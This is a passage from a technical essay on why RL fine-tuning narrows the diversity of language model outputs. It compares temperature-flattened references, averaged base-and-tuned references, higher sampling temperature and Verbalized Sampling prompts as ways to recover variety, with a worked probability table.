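*Whatever Remains Must Be True* attributes the usual loss of coverage to reverse KL being "mode-seeking", which GX-Chen and colleagues dispute for flexible models. The paper's own derivation shows that, as β approaches zero, the optimum of standard training with right-or-wrong rewards approaches the same filtered target p. If the two approaches have nearly the same optimum but produce different coverage, the difference must come from how training proceeds, which GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about optima does not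 cover.

### Flattening, mixing or replacing the reference

Filtering preserves the starting model's relative probabilities of correct answers, so a narrow starting model still gives a narrow target. A developer who has only a tuned model could flatten its distribution with a temperature before using it as the reference. SPL already does this in effect, because its objective is, up to a constant, the standard one with a KL coefficient of α and a reference flattened at temperature α/β. Slocum and colleagues' experiments therefore also test flattening, although their references were ordinary instruction-tuned or SFT models, not strongly collapsed ones.

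Flattening restores spread, but it can use only the tuned model's probabilities. In the table, A to D are good answers and E is wrong. Tuning has reversed the order of B and C and almost eliminated D.

| | A | B | C | D | E (wrong) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 30% | 18% | 10% | 2% | 1.34 nats |
| Tuned model | 97% | 1% | 2% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.15 nats |
| Tuned model at temperature 5 | 49% | 20% | 23% | 3% | 5% | 1.26 nats |
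| Average of base and tuned | 68.5% | 15.5% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.97 nats |

The flattened model has almost as much entropy as the base model, but C is still more likely than B, and the wrong answer is now more likely than D. No positive temperature can change either order. If rounding or a sampling cutoff had reduced D's probability to exactly zero, it would stay at zero.

The average of the two distributions has lower entropy but restores the base model's order among B, C, D and E. It gives every response at least half the probability that either model gives it. If the average is used as the reference, the KL divergence from it therefore exceeds the divergence from the closer of the two models by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which adds at most 0.07 to the penalty at β = 0.1. A fine-tuned model could then stay close to the tuned model's competent answers or return to the base model's variety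 with little penalty. However, the base model's incoherent text would be penalized almost as lightly.

The average has to use the probabilities of whole responses, because averaging at every token would let the base model's errors into the middle of an otherwise good answer. A geometric average, which multiplies the two models' probabilities and takes the square root, would give D only 0.04%, because a near-zero probability in either model pulls the result down.

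Mixed references appear to be untested in the literature. The closest method mixes weights instead of probabilities. Dang, Baek and colleagues found that SFT on reasoning problems lowered pass@k, and they propose interpolating between the weights of different checkpoints as a remedy.

Replacing the reference model during training helps preserve diversity only if the new reference is broader. Some recipes regularly reset the reference to the current model, which reduces diversity because that model is narrower and the same reward is then applied again. A developer could instead use the tuned reference while the model learns the task, then switch to an average of that reference and the base model. If training then ran to its optimum, the first reference would affect stability but not the final diversity.

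### What sampling and prompting can recover

Raising the sampling temperature requires no training, but it has the same limits as flattening and also damages the text. Lanchantin and colleagues found that it did not fix the repeated names in their experiment, because quality fell sharply. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, a DPO model at temperature 1.4 still named its doctor Amelia, while the rest of the sentence broke down into fragments of code. Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 for GRPO and DARLING models of two sizes. DARLING gave better combinations of quality and variety at both sizes, so adjusting the temperature did not make up for the difference in training.

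Changing the prompt works better. Zhang and colleagues, alongside their account of typicality bias, propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, and then draws one. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution gives something closer to the range in its pretraining data. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests. After DPO, a Tulu 3 model kept about a quarter of the base model's diversity with direct requests and about two-thirds with Verbalized Sampling.

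Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from tests on Olmo 3 that changes at inference cannot undo the loss, because semantic diversity hardly changed when they stopped the models from reasoning before answering. That rules out reasoning as the cause of the loss, but they did not ask for several answers at once, so the experiment does not conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results. Training can build a narrow response to the ordinary prompt into the weights and still leave the model able to give other answers to a different prompt.

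At least some of the variety is therefore suppressed rather than erased, since a model cannot list jokes it has lost the ability to write. Other results support this conclusion. Removing the chat template doubled the embedding distance in one of Yun and colleagues' tests, and brief retraining restored steerability in Dierking and colleagues' models.

It is harder to judge how much of the base model's diversity survives tuning, because a model writing a list can use its earlier answers to avoid repetition. Suppose a base model produces 100 jokes equally often and a tuned model produces one of them 97% of the time. If every list from the tuned model contains the same five jokes, drawing evenly from the lists cuts the chance that two draws match from about 94% to 20%. Most diversity scores would show a large recovery, even though 95 jokes would still be missing. Counting distinct answers across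 many separate lists and comparing the total with the base model's would reveal the missing jokes.

Verbalized Sampling does not change the probabilities that the model gives after the original prompt, which are the ones a KL penalty and a soft label use. Even if prompting fully recovered diversity, the model would therefore be no more diverse as a reference or a teacher. A developer would have to collect answers from the lists and train on them as responses to the original prompt. For example, suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%. If it listed all three every time and the developer sampled them evenly, each would make up a third of the new training data, but the model's soft label would still be 97/2/1.
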